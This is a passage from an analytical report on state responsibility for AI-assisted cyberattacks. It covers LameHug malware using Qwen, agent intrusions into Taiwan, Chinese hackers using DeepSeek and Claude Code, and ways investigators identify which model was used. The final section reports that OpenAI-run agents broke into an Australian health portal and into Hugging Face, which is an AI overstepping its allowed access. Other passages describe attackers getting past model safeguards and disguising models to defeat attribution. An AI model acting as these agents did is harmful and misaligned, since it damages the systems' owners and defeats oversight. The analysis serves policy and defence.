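In July 2021 an international group of news organisations published findings from a leaked list of phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected as possible targets. Al-Monitor (2021) reported that the list included the numbers of Macron and several French ministers. A number on the list did not prove that anyone had hacked the phone, and NSO rejected the reports. The journalists linked the French numbers to Morocco, which denied having used Pegasus.

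Macron telephoned Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, at the end of July to make sure that Israel was investigating. France also partly froze diplomatic, security and intelligence cooperation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2021), which relied on Israeli officials. In October Israel's national security adviser went secretly to Paris and offered to ban the hacking of French numbers in any future deal between an Israeli spyware company and another country. France confirmed the talks and said it had asked for guarantees, according to The Wire. On 1 November Macron and Bennett met in Glasgow and agreed to deal with the matter "discreetly", according to an Israeli official quoted by Euronews.

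France pressed Israel without publicly accusing it of spying. It wanted Israel to investigate and to change the terms of future sales, and Israel could do both because it controlled the licences. France would also have struggled to make a legal claim. It would have had to show that Israeli officials knew what the buyer intended, and lawyers disagree about whether peacetime espionage breaks international law.

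The French government had another reason to be discreet, since it had considered buying Pegasus itself. Layan, Mansouri and Vénétitay (2026), in *While France was considering buying Pegasus, Morocco was spying on its ministers*, describe months of discussions about a purchase likely to cost €60 million to €80 million. Macron vetoed it in late 2020, citing sovereignty and the risk to France's reputation.

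Layan and colleagues also report much stronger evidence of hacking than the public had in 2021. France's cybersecurity agency found traces of Pegasus on the phones of seven people who were ministers at the time, including the defence minister, Florence Parly. Some of the traces were email addresses that had appeared in attacks on other people of interest to Morocco. France's foreign intelligence service told a court that Morocco had used NSO's products since at least 2017. If this evidence is right, Israel gave France bad information. NSO's co-founder told investigators that Israel's defence minister, Benny Gantz, had handed Parly a report certifying that nobody had targeted a French politician with Pegasus.

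Morocco still denies all the allegations, and France has largely moved on. Sébastien Lecornu, whose phone was also among the seven, is now prime minister. In July 2026, the same week the findings came out, he went to Rabat with 12 ministers to strengthen the two countries' reconciliation.

### The American blacklist and Israel's response

In the same week as the Glasgow meeting, the Biden administration added NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, to the Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to sell them technology. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), the two had supplied spyware to governments that used it against officials, journalists, activists and others. The administration also listed a Russian company and a Singaporean one. The Hill's *Commerce Department blacklists four groups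 linked to cyber surveillance operations* reported the State Department's statement that it was not taking action against the countries where the companies were located. This spared Israel, which had approved NSO's exports.

Israel tightened its rules anyway. Later in November 2021, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the Defence Ministry had cut the list of countries to which companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37, dropping Morocco. In December the ministry required buyers to sign a more detailed declaration that they would use the tools only against terrorism and serious crime. Israel was under pressure from both France and the United States, so it is difficult to say which mattered more. The American blacklist probably hurt NSO more than the French complaint did. The company was still on it in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against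 Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026).

### What happened in court

WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, brought the best-known lawsuit against NSO after an attack on 1,400 of its users in 2019. A jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages in 2025. The judge thought this excessive and cut the damages to $4 million, but also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users, according to Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*. WhatsApp won because NSO had misused WhatsApp's infrastructure to reach the phones. The developer of an open-weight model ordinarily takes no part in an attack, so WhatsApp's victory would not help the hospital much in a claim against the developer.

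WhatsApp returned to court in June 2026 and accused NSO of breaking the order. Its evidence was a statement by one of its security engineers, who had found 23 new accounts with signs that Meta associated with NSO. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had found them, because spyware companies could use the explanation to hide better. In October the judge ruled that the statement was not clear and convincing evidence (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 for similar reasons. Companies that host AI models may face the same choice between disclosing their methods and losing a case if a court asks them to prove who ran an agent.

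Individual victims have had mixed results. Journalists at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, sued NSO in California over at least 226 Pegasus attacks, which they argued had relied on infrastructure in the state. A judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction on 30 September 2026, and their lawyers plan to appeal (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*). In Britain, two Bahraini dissidents had more success suing the state they say spied on them. The Supreme Court ruled in July 2026 that Bahrain could not claim immunity for harm done by spyware on British soil (Pundyk, 2026, *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States*). That case concerned a different product, FinSpy, from an Anglo-German group of companies. The dissidents did not sue Britain or Germany, and neither WhatsApp nor the journalists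 sued Israel.

### Leaked, licensed and published tools

| | Leaked exploit (WannaCry) | Licensed spyware (Pegasus) | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The NSA kept the flaw from Microsoft | NSO and Israel kept the customers secret | Anyone can examine the weights, though the developer may keep its test results secret |
| Negligence | The NSA failed to guard its tool | Israel may have approved buyers whom it had reason to distrust | The developer may have tested too little before it chose to publish |
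| State licensing | None. The state built the tool itself | The Defence Ministry oversaw exports | No approval of individual users, though a state may control the release |
| Profit | None | NSO charged governments large sums | Nothing from a free download, though the developer may sell related services |
| Known operator | Unknown to the public for five months, then North Korea | NSO knew its customers. French evidence points to Morocco, which denies it | The developer has no record of who runs a copy |
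| Remedy afterwards | Patch the flaw | Cut off the customer or refuse the next licence | No patch or recall reaches copies already downloaded |

Much of what angered people about WannaCry and Pegasus is missing when a company openly publishes weights. Smith's complaint about secrecy does not apply, because other governments can test the model the day it comes out. It would apply if the developer or its government had found in testing that the model could break into hospital networks and published it without warning anyone. The profit motive is also weaker, because NSO earned its money from the governments that misused its product, whereas Alibaba earns nothing from an attacker who downloads Qwen and rents servers elsewhere.

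The comparison is less favourable to the developer on negligence. The NSA could say that its tool was stolen. A developer that publishes weights is more like the Shadow Brokers, because it deliberately lets anyone copy them. But the Shadow Brokers published tools built for breaking into computers, and most people who download a language model have ordinary uses for it. A harmed government would be treating Qwen as a weapon if it ignored those uses.

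The lack of a known operator would probably expose the home country to blame more than anything else. France could take its complaint to Israel because somebody there knew who had bought Pegasus. China could not produce a list of the people running Qwen, even if it wanted to help. A suspicious government might take "we don't know" for a refusal to cooperate, particularly if it had nobody else to accuse.

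### Does a licence attract more blame?

A state might attract more blame for licensing a tool than for just being home to its maker. France's behaviour fits this. It froze some of its cooperation with Israel and asked for guarantees about future sales, even though there was no public evidence that Israel had used Pegasus against French ministers.

The American blacklist fits less well with the idea that blame rises with a state's involvement. The State Department took no action against the blacklisted companies' home countries, so Israel, which had licensed the exports, was treated no worse than Singapore. WannaCry fits worst, because the United States had built the exploit itself but faced no diplomatic freeze like the one France imposed on Israel.

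FinSpy is closer to a case of mere hosting. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers with selling it to Turkey without the export licence that German law required. Other governments do not seem to have treated Germany as responsible. This supports the inference less than it seems to, because many of the victims were dissidents whose own governments had bought the software. No foreign ministry was likely to complain on their behalf, whereas in the Pegasus case Macron could telephone Bennett himself.

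The cases are too few, and differ in too many other ways, to prove the general inference. There is better support for the narrower claim that a licence gives the harmed state something specific to demand. France could ask Israel to exclude French phone numbers from the next contract. After an attack with a downloaded Chinese model, France could ask China only to help with the investigation and take more care over the next release.

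A licence also makes it harder for a government to deny involvement. China's draft export controls of 2026 could weaken its position if officials began to approve individual models for publication. Each approval would cover every future user, including people the officials would never have sold to.

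## LameHug: a Chinese model in malware attributed to Russia

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned that government offices were receiving emails sent in the name of a ministry. Opening the attachment installed malware that CERT-UA called LameHug. According to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), the malware got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a language model for writing code, through a service run by Hugging Face. With moderate confidence, CERT-UA linked the attack to APT28, a Russian hacking group also known as Fancy Bear.

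Alibaba developed the model, so LameHug resembles the hospital case. But Ukraine had a suspect from the start, and the attackers used a hosted copy of the model instead of running their own.

### What the model did

The malware contained a few requests in plain English. The model turned them into commands for gathering information about the computer and copying documents. The malware then ran these commands and sent the results to the attackers. A system administrator might make similar requests, so the attackers probably did not need to train away the model's refusals.

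Gianpaolo Russo is an engineer at MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking techniques. In Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, he calls the operation "fairly primitive" and says that people had scripted all the control, leaving only low-level work to the model. LameHug was not an agent, because it did not choose its own steps towards a goal. The people who wrote it had decided what to steal, so a lawyer would not have to ask whether anyone had chosen the target.

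Russo also explains that an attacker might use a model because a security program that scanned the file would have found only descriptions of tasks, not malicious code. But LameHug had to contact an outside company whenever it needed commands, and that company could have refused. Simonovich (2025), in *Analyzing LAMEHUG*, estimates that the attackers used about 270 Hugging Face tokens, which are codes that show whose account a request comes from. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the same malware PromptSteal, concludes that the attackers had probably stolen them. Hugging Face could have revoked the tokens once it knew about them, but if they were stolen, the account records would have led it to other victims, not to the attackers.

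### The countries involved

| Role | Who | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | APT28, with moderate confidence | Russia |
| Developer of the model | Alibaba | China |
| Service that received the requests | Hugging Face | France and the United States |
| Compute host (company) | Probably Hyperbolic | Location of the machines not public |
| Victim | Government officials | Ukraine |

Hugging Face, which The Stack describes as a French-American company, may not have run the model itself, since partner companies power the service, according to Hugging Face's *Inference Providers*. Simonovich lists a web address used by the malware that includes the name of one partner, Hyperbolic, so Hyperbolic's machines probably ran Qwen. Hyperbolic says that customers without a Hyperbolic key can send requests through Hugging Face and pay Hugging Face for them. Hyperbolic may therefore have known less about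 the customer than Hugging Face did.

The table could also have included Germany. Some versions of LameHug posed as an image generator, and Simonovich found that they called Flux, an image model from the German company Black Forest Labs, while copying the victim's files. If supplying a model were enough to make a country responsible, Ukraine could have blamed Germany too.

Only Russia's legal position is straightforward. Simonovich associates APT28 with a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. If that is right, the attack was Russia's own act, because the GRU is a state organ, and Ukraine would not need to prove effective control. Ukraine's "moderate confidence" might not satisfy a court that required the attackers to be identified with reasonable certainty, but Ukraine was warning its officials, not bringing a claim. Nothing suggests that Chinese officials knew of the attack,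 or that anyone had warned officials in the country where the machines were located.

### Whom the official and analytical bodies named

CERT-UA's parent agency, the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection (SSSCIP), published its own notice on 28 July. That notice, *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), adds that Russian special services control APT28. It does not name the model or mention Hugging Face.

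Other organisations later made the accusation against Russia more firmly than CERT-UA had. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, points out in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) that CERT-UA gave no reasons for its attribution. Google nevertheless said without hedging that APT28 used the malware. It may have had its own evidence, since it had identified the malware in June, before CERT-UA received the emails. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), a catalogue entry based on other organisations' reports, also omits CERT-UA's qualifier "moderate confidence".

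| Body | Operator | Model and service | Alibaba or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-UA | APT28, moderate confidence | Qwen, Hugging Face | Neither |
| SSSCIP | APT28, moderate confidence | A language model, not named | Neither |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | APT28, no hedge | Qwen, Hugging Face | Neither, in its account of this attack |
| MITRE | APT28, no hedge | Qwen, Hugging Face | Neither |
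| AI Incident Database's *Incident 1220* | APT28, moderate confidence | Qwen, Hugging Face | Alibaba, as an alleged developer |

Neither Ukraine nor any of its allies appears to have publicly blamed Alibaba, China or Hugging Face, although a private complaint or a remark by a single legislator could easily have gone unnoticed. The Hacker News (2025) identified Alibaba Cloud as the model's developer, but only as a technical detail. Its article included no comment from Alibaba or Hugging Face, and neither company seems to have made a public statement about the attack.

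### What the AI Incident Database entry asserts

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, has an entry on LameHug that lists Alibaba and Hugging Face as alleged developers of the system and APT28 as its alleged deployer. This entry is the closest thing to a formal record against Alibaba.

The database uses "developer" more broadly than most people would. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines it as whoever "built, trained, supplied, or materially produced" the technology. Hugging Face fits because it supplied access to Qwen, though it did not train the model. The deployer is whoever chose or used the system in the event, who may be an attacker. Atherton and McGregor also state that the database does not rule on every claim it records, and that calling a system "implicated" does not mean its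 developer acted unlawfully or the system was defective.

The entry therefore claims that public reports connect the two companies' technology with a harmful event, but not that either company knew about the attack or was careless. It makes no claim about China. An automated classification in the same entry lists the main cause as human and intentional, which points to the attackers.

Alibaba openly says that it developed Qwen, so the word "alleged" makes an undisputed fact sound like a charge. A related AI Incident Database page, *APT28*, omits the word and lists both companies as developers involved in the incident. The entry also lists Flux among the implicated systems without naming Black Forest Labs as a developer, and counts Fancy Bear and APT28 as two deployers, although they are the same group. It would therefore be unwise to treat the entry as a careful division of responsibility.

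It is debatable whether LameHug would pass the database's current test for inclusion, in which editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Mishcon de Reya thought the model's effect "relatively minor" and suggested it might have saved the attackers a few hours of work. On that view, they could have written the commands themselves and stolen the same documents. However, Atherton and McGregor also say the database includes deliberate misuse of AI.

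These caveats can disappear when somebody counts the entries. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which builds on the database, ranks alleged developers by number of incidents, with OpenAI first and Meta second. It also reports that a growing share of incidents with a substantial national security impact are "attributed to OpenAI", which a hurried reader could take to mean that OpenAI carried them out. If somebody used the same field to rank countries, LameHug would count against China, and the ranking would not show that the suspected attackers were Russian.

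### PromptLock and OpenAI's model

In August 2025, a few weeks after the LameHug alert, the Slovak security company ESET announced what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program, PromptLock, used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released earlier that month. ESET said it had not seen PromptLock in real attacks and that the program looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work. About a week later it emerged that researchers at New York University had built it as a prototype. They had uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a website for checking suspicious files, where ESET found it.

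For that week, people knew which model PromptLock used but not who had made the program. No government appears to have blamed OpenAI or the United States, then or later. This is weak evidence that governments are more lenient towards American models, because PromptLock had no victims. Google lists it as experimental, and the AI Incident Database would normally exclude a proof of concept that had harmed nobody.

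The episode is more useful as a warning about attribution. ESET identified the model correctly, but could not tell from this whether a criminal gang or a university laboratory had written the malware.

### Why the model's origin attracted so little attention

If Ukraine kept quiet about Qwen, it was probably not to avoid offending China. Ukraine did have diplomatic reasons for caution, since China is a major trading partner whose factories make many of the parts in Ukrainian drones. But President Zelensky had already publicly accused China in April 2025 of supplying Russia with gunpowder and artillery, which Beijing denied. CERT-UA also named the model, and anyone could have looked up who made it. SSSCIP omitted the name, but it omitted Hugging Face too, so it was more likely shortening a technical document than protecting China.

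CERT-UA may not have discussed the model's Chinese origin simply because it wrote the alert to help people find and remove the malware. Such alerts name tools without discussing where they come from. CERT-UA also mentioned Python, the programming language the attackers used, without saying who maintains it.

The lack of known damage probably mattered more, at least outside Ukraine. The Hacker News reported that nobody knew how well the attack had worked. Simonovich judged that APT28 was testing the technique, partly because the code was simple and did little to hide its use of AI. Even a test could do harm, since the targets were real officials and Google saw continued development of the malware. But foreign politicians had nothing to respond to like the hospital appointments cancelled because of WannaCry. The lack of known damage does not explain why Ukraine named APT28 and ignored Alibaba,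 because it gave Ukraine less reason to accuse either.

A better explanation for that difference is that the model was easy to replace. Russo's team had built a nearly identical prototype in its own laboratory. Google found another piece of experimental malware, PromptFlux, that used Google's own closed model, Gemini, to rewrite the malware's code. A different Russian-linked group has used ChatGPT and Gemini against Ukrainian targets since August 2025, according to an AI-written summary in OECD's *Russian-Linked GREYVIBE Hackers Use AI Tools in Cyberattacks on Ukraine* (2026). APT28 could probably have managed without Qwen, but the makers of WannaCry would have found it much harder to replace the NSA's exploit.

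Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PromptFlux and trained Gemini to refuse similar requests. A critic of open weights could object that Alibaba had no way to do this for a copy of Qwen on another company's machines. But Hugging Face and the compute host could still have cut off the attackers using LameHug. If Ukraine had wanted to complain to a company, it would have had more reason to ask those two what they had noticed than to question Alibaba.

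The best-supported explanation is that Ukraine already had an enemy to blame. It had been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion for more than three years, and its first alert named both the model and the Russian suspect. After WannaCry, by contrast, governments took months to name North Korea publicly. Ukraine's allies were also already pursuing APT28, and an argument about Alibaba would have distracted them. In the same month as the alert, Britain linked the group to different malware and sanctioned 18 Russians, Resilience Media reported.

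If this explanation is right, Alibaba and China escaped blame mainly because Russia was the suspect, and they could not count on escaping it after an anonymous attack. They would also be more likely to be blamed if the suspected operator were Chinese, as in the attacks on Taiwan by Chinese groups using Chinese models.

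## AI-agent attacks on Taiwan and the problem of identifying the model

In July 2026 hackers used a team of AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems. Experts suspected China, but nobody has publicly identified the model the agents ran on. In August the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 reported that hacking groups tied to the Chinese state were using DeepSeek and other open models. A government that wanted to blame China for its models would find these cases more tempting than LameHug, because the suspect in LameHug was Russian.

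### The July intrusion

The Israeli security company Dream reconstructed the intrusion from an online archive of 1,395 of the attackers' own files, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Up to eight agents worked at once over four days. They mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They also targeted government suppliers, at least seven energy companies and the nuclear safety agency. Dream did not name the government, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan's, according to *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026).

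The agents planned part of the work themselves. When they needed new techniques, they searched vulnerability databases and published security research, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. But Dream said such a system takes careful human adjustment, and a security researcher told Blanchard and Satter that somebody still had to choose the target and set the objective. If so, people chose the target, as with LameHug, but this time nobody has publicly named them.

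The attackers built their system from two free agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw. Only the frameworks are known to be open-source, although CyberScoop wrote that the attackers had used "open-source artificial intelligence models". Both frameworks can work with many models, including closed American ones. The attackers got past the model's safeguards, but this does little to identify the model because both open and closed models have safeguards.

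The AI Incident Database lists the alleged developers as Peter Steinberger, the Austrian who created OpenClaw; Nous Research, the American maker of Hermes; and unnamed developers of language models. Steinberger and Nous Research are the only suppliers anyone has identified, and nobody seems to blame Austria or the United States for the attacks.

### Taiwan's cautious statement

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed on 13 August that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies (Focus Taiwan, *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, 2026). The ministry said the attack combined manual work with agents, which sounds less autonomous than Dream's account. It also said it had fully investigated the source, but did not mention China. Blanchard and Satter got no immediate reply from Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office.

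Liu reports in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* that Dream would not confirm where the attackers came from either. The experts who suspected China pointed to simplified Chinese in internal documents linked to the attack. That clue is reasonable but weak, since people in Singapore and Malaysia also use simplified Chinese and anyone can plant it. Chinese models also sometimes switch into Chinese while working on a request in another language, so when agents carry out an attack, an investigator could mistake the model's language for the operator's.

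Taiwan does not usually hesitate to accuse China. Its National Security Bureau said in January that Chinese cyberattacks on key infrastructure had averaged 2.63 million a day in 2025. The ministry may have been less sure this time, or may have wanted to hide how it had traced the attack. Its published advice, the National Information Sharing and Analysis Center's *In response to emerging AI cybersecurity threats and cybersecurity incidents* (2026), told agencies on 31 August to list idle websites, test machines and other systems that should not be open to the public.

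### TeamT5's figures

TeamT5's findings appeared in Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), which NDTV republished as *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The company said that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and writing malware. The article gives no starting figure, total or period, and does not define an attack, so readers cannot tell whether TeamT5 counted attempts or successful intrusions.

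Even a carefully measured doubling would not prove that AI caused it. Beijing might have ordered more attacks, or TeamT5 might have become better at noticing them. The National Security Bureau's count rose by only 6 percent in 2025, but it probably measures something different and covers an earlier period, so it does not refute TeamT5's figure.

TeamT5 has better evidence that the groups used DeepSeek. It obtained scripts and logs showing hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using the model at several stages of their attacks. A group called Grimfengxi used it to write exploits, and another called Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email with a Chinese model that was "likely DeepSeek". TeamT5 acknowledged that it could not always identify the model.

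According to TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, Chinese hackers choose DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has weak safeguards. US government tests of DeepSeek's models also found their safeguards weak. TeamT5 had not seen an attack that used Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, and thought it was too expensive for hackers to run.

The same hackers also want American models. A group called Slime22 used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. Another Taiwanese security company, CyCraft, found that a small company selling hacking software had used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. At least four hacking groups bought that company's software, and one group's activity overlaps with that of Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. DeepSeek, China's Foreign Ministry and the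 Chinese embassy in Washington did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

### A hacker in Zhuhai

Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had connected DeepSeek to Hermes in a report published on 30 July (Poireault, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*). Unit 42 placed the hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, called the activity opportunistic, and reported no link to the Chinese state.

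In one session in May, the agent received a task and then worked without any further instructions that Unit 42 could recover. It looked for computers running a vulnerable program and, when its attack failed, switched to a more widely used program. It then probed about 40 systems in China, found three that were vulnerable and failed to break into any of them. The attacks known to have worked, including data theft from three organisations, were manual, as was a persistent attack on a government body in Malaysia.

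In the recovered session, the agent's second attempt targeted Chinese victims, though a headline about a Chinese hacker using DeepSeek could easily give the impression that a Chinese model had attacked foreigners. Holding a country responsible simply because the model's developer is based there would mean blaming China for an attack on Chinese targets.

The hacker also had not downloaded the model. The agent sent its requests to DeepSeek's own service, so DeepSeek could have logged them and closed the account, as the provider of a closed model could. TeamT5's published findings do not make clear whether the groups it watched used that service or ran their own copies. The answer greatly affects what anyone could have expected DeepSeek to do.

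### The campaign that used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it described as Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). Anthropic had noticed the campaign in September. It closed the accounts, warned the affected organisations and reported that a few intrusions had succeeded.

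Claude is a closed American model, but no government appears to have blamed the United States. A committee of the House of Representatives asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. The committee treated the hackers as working for China and wanted to know how to defend against the next such attack. The Chinese government usually responds to such accusations by saying that it opposes hacking and that the accuser has no proof.

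Anthropic could identify the model with certainty because Anthropic was running it. Its identification of the hackers is harder to assess, and outside researchers complained that it had published few technical details. Anthropic also had a commercial and political interest in how people understood the attack, since it had already barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services. Its account may still be right, but a court would want to see the evidence.

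In all these cases, governments seem to have paid much more attention to the suspected operator than to the model. Taiwan did not accuse China over the July intrusion, and no government appears to have publicly blamed China simply because hackers had used DeepSeek. China is still in an awkward position, because its hackers are usually the ones suspected. A suspicious government can point to both the operator and the model without saying which one its accusation depends on.

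### How investigators identify a model

Investigators can look for evidence of a model in five places. What they can learn depends largely on whether the attacker used a company's service or ran the model locally, on a computer the attacker controlled.

| Evidence | What investigators need | If someone has trained the model further | If the attacker runs it locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and settings | The attacker's computer, or files left exposed | They may record only the new model's name | Still useful, but no provider can confirm them |
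| Provider records | A provider that keeps them and will share them | Still useful if the provider ran the altered model | None exist |
| Text left in code | Scripts or malware that the model wrote | The style may change | Still useful |
| Output fingerprints | A working copy that answers test questions | The answers may change | Investigators must first get hold of the copy |
| Comparison of weights | The model file and the possible originals | Usually still works, except after distillation into a separate model | Works if investigators seize the file |

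Unit 42 could identify DeepSeek in the Zhuhai case because logs recorded where the agent had sent its requests. It had those logs by luck, because the agent, following an instruction from the hacker, had started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the entire workspace to the internet. Dream also had the attackers' files but could not determine the model from them.

The model name in a log can also be wrong. Software for running models locally usually lets users give a model any name, so an attacker could label a copy of Llama "Qwen". The Zhuhai hacker sent requests for Claude and OpenAI's models through an outside proxy service, and a dishonest operator of such a service could pass them to a cheaper model. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for identifying models from logs, and one would be of limited use when the main danger is forgery.

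Genuine logs sometimes point to two countries. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Hunt.io found an exposed folder of 2,431 files on a server in Hong Kong, with operators' notes in simplified Chinese (Paganini, 2026, *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign*). The security company Deepwatch describes a campaign against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan in which the attackers used DeepSeek for reasoning and Claude Code for running commands. Users can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, so its name in a log does not prove that the attackers used a Claude model. If they did, an accuser who blamed the model's home country would have to choose between China and the United States, or blame both.

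Provider records are much harder for an attacker to forge. Before Unit 42 contacted OpenAI, the company had disabled an account it believed belonged to the Zhuhai hacker. But records identify only an account, which may be stolen, as the accounts LameHug used probably were. Providers do not appear to publish how often they link an account to the wrong attacker.

Text left in code can identify the model. CERT-UA could identify Qwen in LameHug because the malware contained the model's name. Without such text, investigators have to rely on style. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that identified which of five models had written a C program with 95.4 percent accuracy. But the researchers knew that one of the five had written each program. An investigator does not know this, and a classifier with five possible answers will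 choose one of them even if a sixth model wrote the program.

A model's description of itself is weak evidence of which model it is. When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users found that its responses sometimes identified it as ChatGPT, probably because its training data included ChatGPT's outputs. An investigator who relied on those responses would have attributed the model to OpenAI in the United States instead of DeepSeek in China.

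Output fingerprinting is a more active method, in which investigators put chosen questions to a model and compare its answers with those of known models. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95 percent accuracy using as few as eight questions. Getting an agent to answer during an attack is difficult, because its task doesn't require it to reply to investigators. Further training can also change the answers, particularly if an attacker sets out to disguise the model. Accuracy measured on known models is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a previously unseen, altered version.

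Comparing weights works better when a model has been trained further, because the training usually changes the weights too little to hide their origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared 210 pairs from 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. The tests still worked after one model in a pair had been trained much further. This would probably be the best method in the hospital case, because the police had seized the altered model. An attacker who runs a model locally leaves no provider's records, but does leave a file that investigators might find. Dream had an archive of the attackers' work, but nothing suggests that it contained the weights.

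Comparing weights may not reveal a model's source if the model was made by distillation. If a developer trains a new model from scratch on another model's outputs, the two may write alike, but their weights will have no common origin. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B would be particularly confusing because its weights would match Meta's Llama, while its reasoning might resemble that of DeepSeek's R1, so experts could truthfully tell a minister that it was either American or Chinese.

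AI may be making an attack's operator harder to identify. Investigators often recognise a hacking group by the malware it reuses. Chinese hackers are now using AI to build up their stock of malware, and Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, expects this to make it much harder to group attacks by who carried them out. Accusers might then be tempted to rely more on which model was used.

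### Kang Lee's argument about reporting

Kang Lee works on technology and geopolitics in Asia at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop than attacks using Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, because the Chinese companies do not report criminal misuse of their products. Hackers therefore escape the authorities' attention, and attacks keep increasing.

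The public knows about the 2025 Claude campaign because Anthropic chose to disclose it. DeepSeek does not seem to have published anything comparable. Several of the attacks that used Chinese models are known only because the attackers were careless with their files, and more careful hackers may be doing the same thing undetected.

The claim about growth is less convincing. Lee also describes QScan, a scanning system built without AI agents for a contractor whose clients included China's army and Ministry of State Security. The group behind it operated from May 2018 until June 2026, and the US Justice Department seized its domains in August. Chinese hackers evidently worked on a large scale for years before they could use DeepSeek. AI companies' silence may help them, but it cannot be the main reason for attacks that were already common.

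Lee's argument is strongest against DeepSeek as a service provider. In the Zhuhai case, DeepSeek had the same sort of opportunity as OpenAI to notice what its customer was doing. Unit 42 acknowledges help from OpenAI and mentions none from DeepSeek, though it does not say whether it asked DeepSeek for any. A company that sells access to a capable model can reasonably be expected to look for abuse and warn victims. This expectation would apply even if DeepSeek had never released a model's weights, and American providers should have to meet it too.

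Once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer has no record of its use to report, whatever the developer's nationality. PromptLock used OpenAI's open-weight model on a local machine, so OpenAI would have had no record of it. Critics can fairly count this as a drawback of publishing weights, but they should also count the benefits to defenders, whom closed models sometimes refuse to help. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model when it was attacked in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

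Developers can still be blamed for weak safeguards. Unit 42 and TeamT5 both concluded that hackers had chosen DeepSeek partly because its safeguards were weak. Stronger safeguards would hinder attackers more on DeepSeek's own service than in a downloaded copy, where an attacker can remove them with further training. A complaint about safeguards is therefore also strongest where DeepSeek runs the model itself.

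Lee's argument is harder to turn into a complaint against China. International law does not clearly require a state to make its AI companies report misuse, and no American federal law required Anthropic to publish what it found in 2025. China's government could require DeepSeek to report misuse, but many people would reasonably doubt that it would let the company expose hackers who worked for the state. If the hackers do work for the state, however, China is already legally responsible for their attacks, including those in which they use Claude.

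China would be more exposed to blame if private hackers attacked another country through DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek keeps users' data on servers in China and probably runs the model there too, so China would be both the developer's home country and the country hosting the computing. Suppose Malaysia sent Beijing the address of an agent that was attacking Malaysian ministries, with proof that its requests were going to DeepSeek. Chinese officials could order the company to close the account that day. If they did nothing, Malaysia would have a much stronger claim that China had breached its duty of due diligence than if the agent ran on a downloaded copy of the model.

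## OpenAI's agents in Australia and at Hugging Face: harm with no hostile operator

In June 2026 an agent run by OpenAI's researchers broke into an Australian government health portal, and in July hundreds of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI operated all of these agents and had developed the closed models they ran on, which it still controlled. Neither case therefore shows what happens when a developer publishes a model and a stranger runs it.

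The two cases are still the best evidence of how governments react when nobody ordered the harm. Ukraine could blame Russia for LameHug, and experts suspected China of the July attack on Taiwan. But Australia had no enemy to accuse, so it had to decide how much to blame OpenAI and whether to blame the United States at all.

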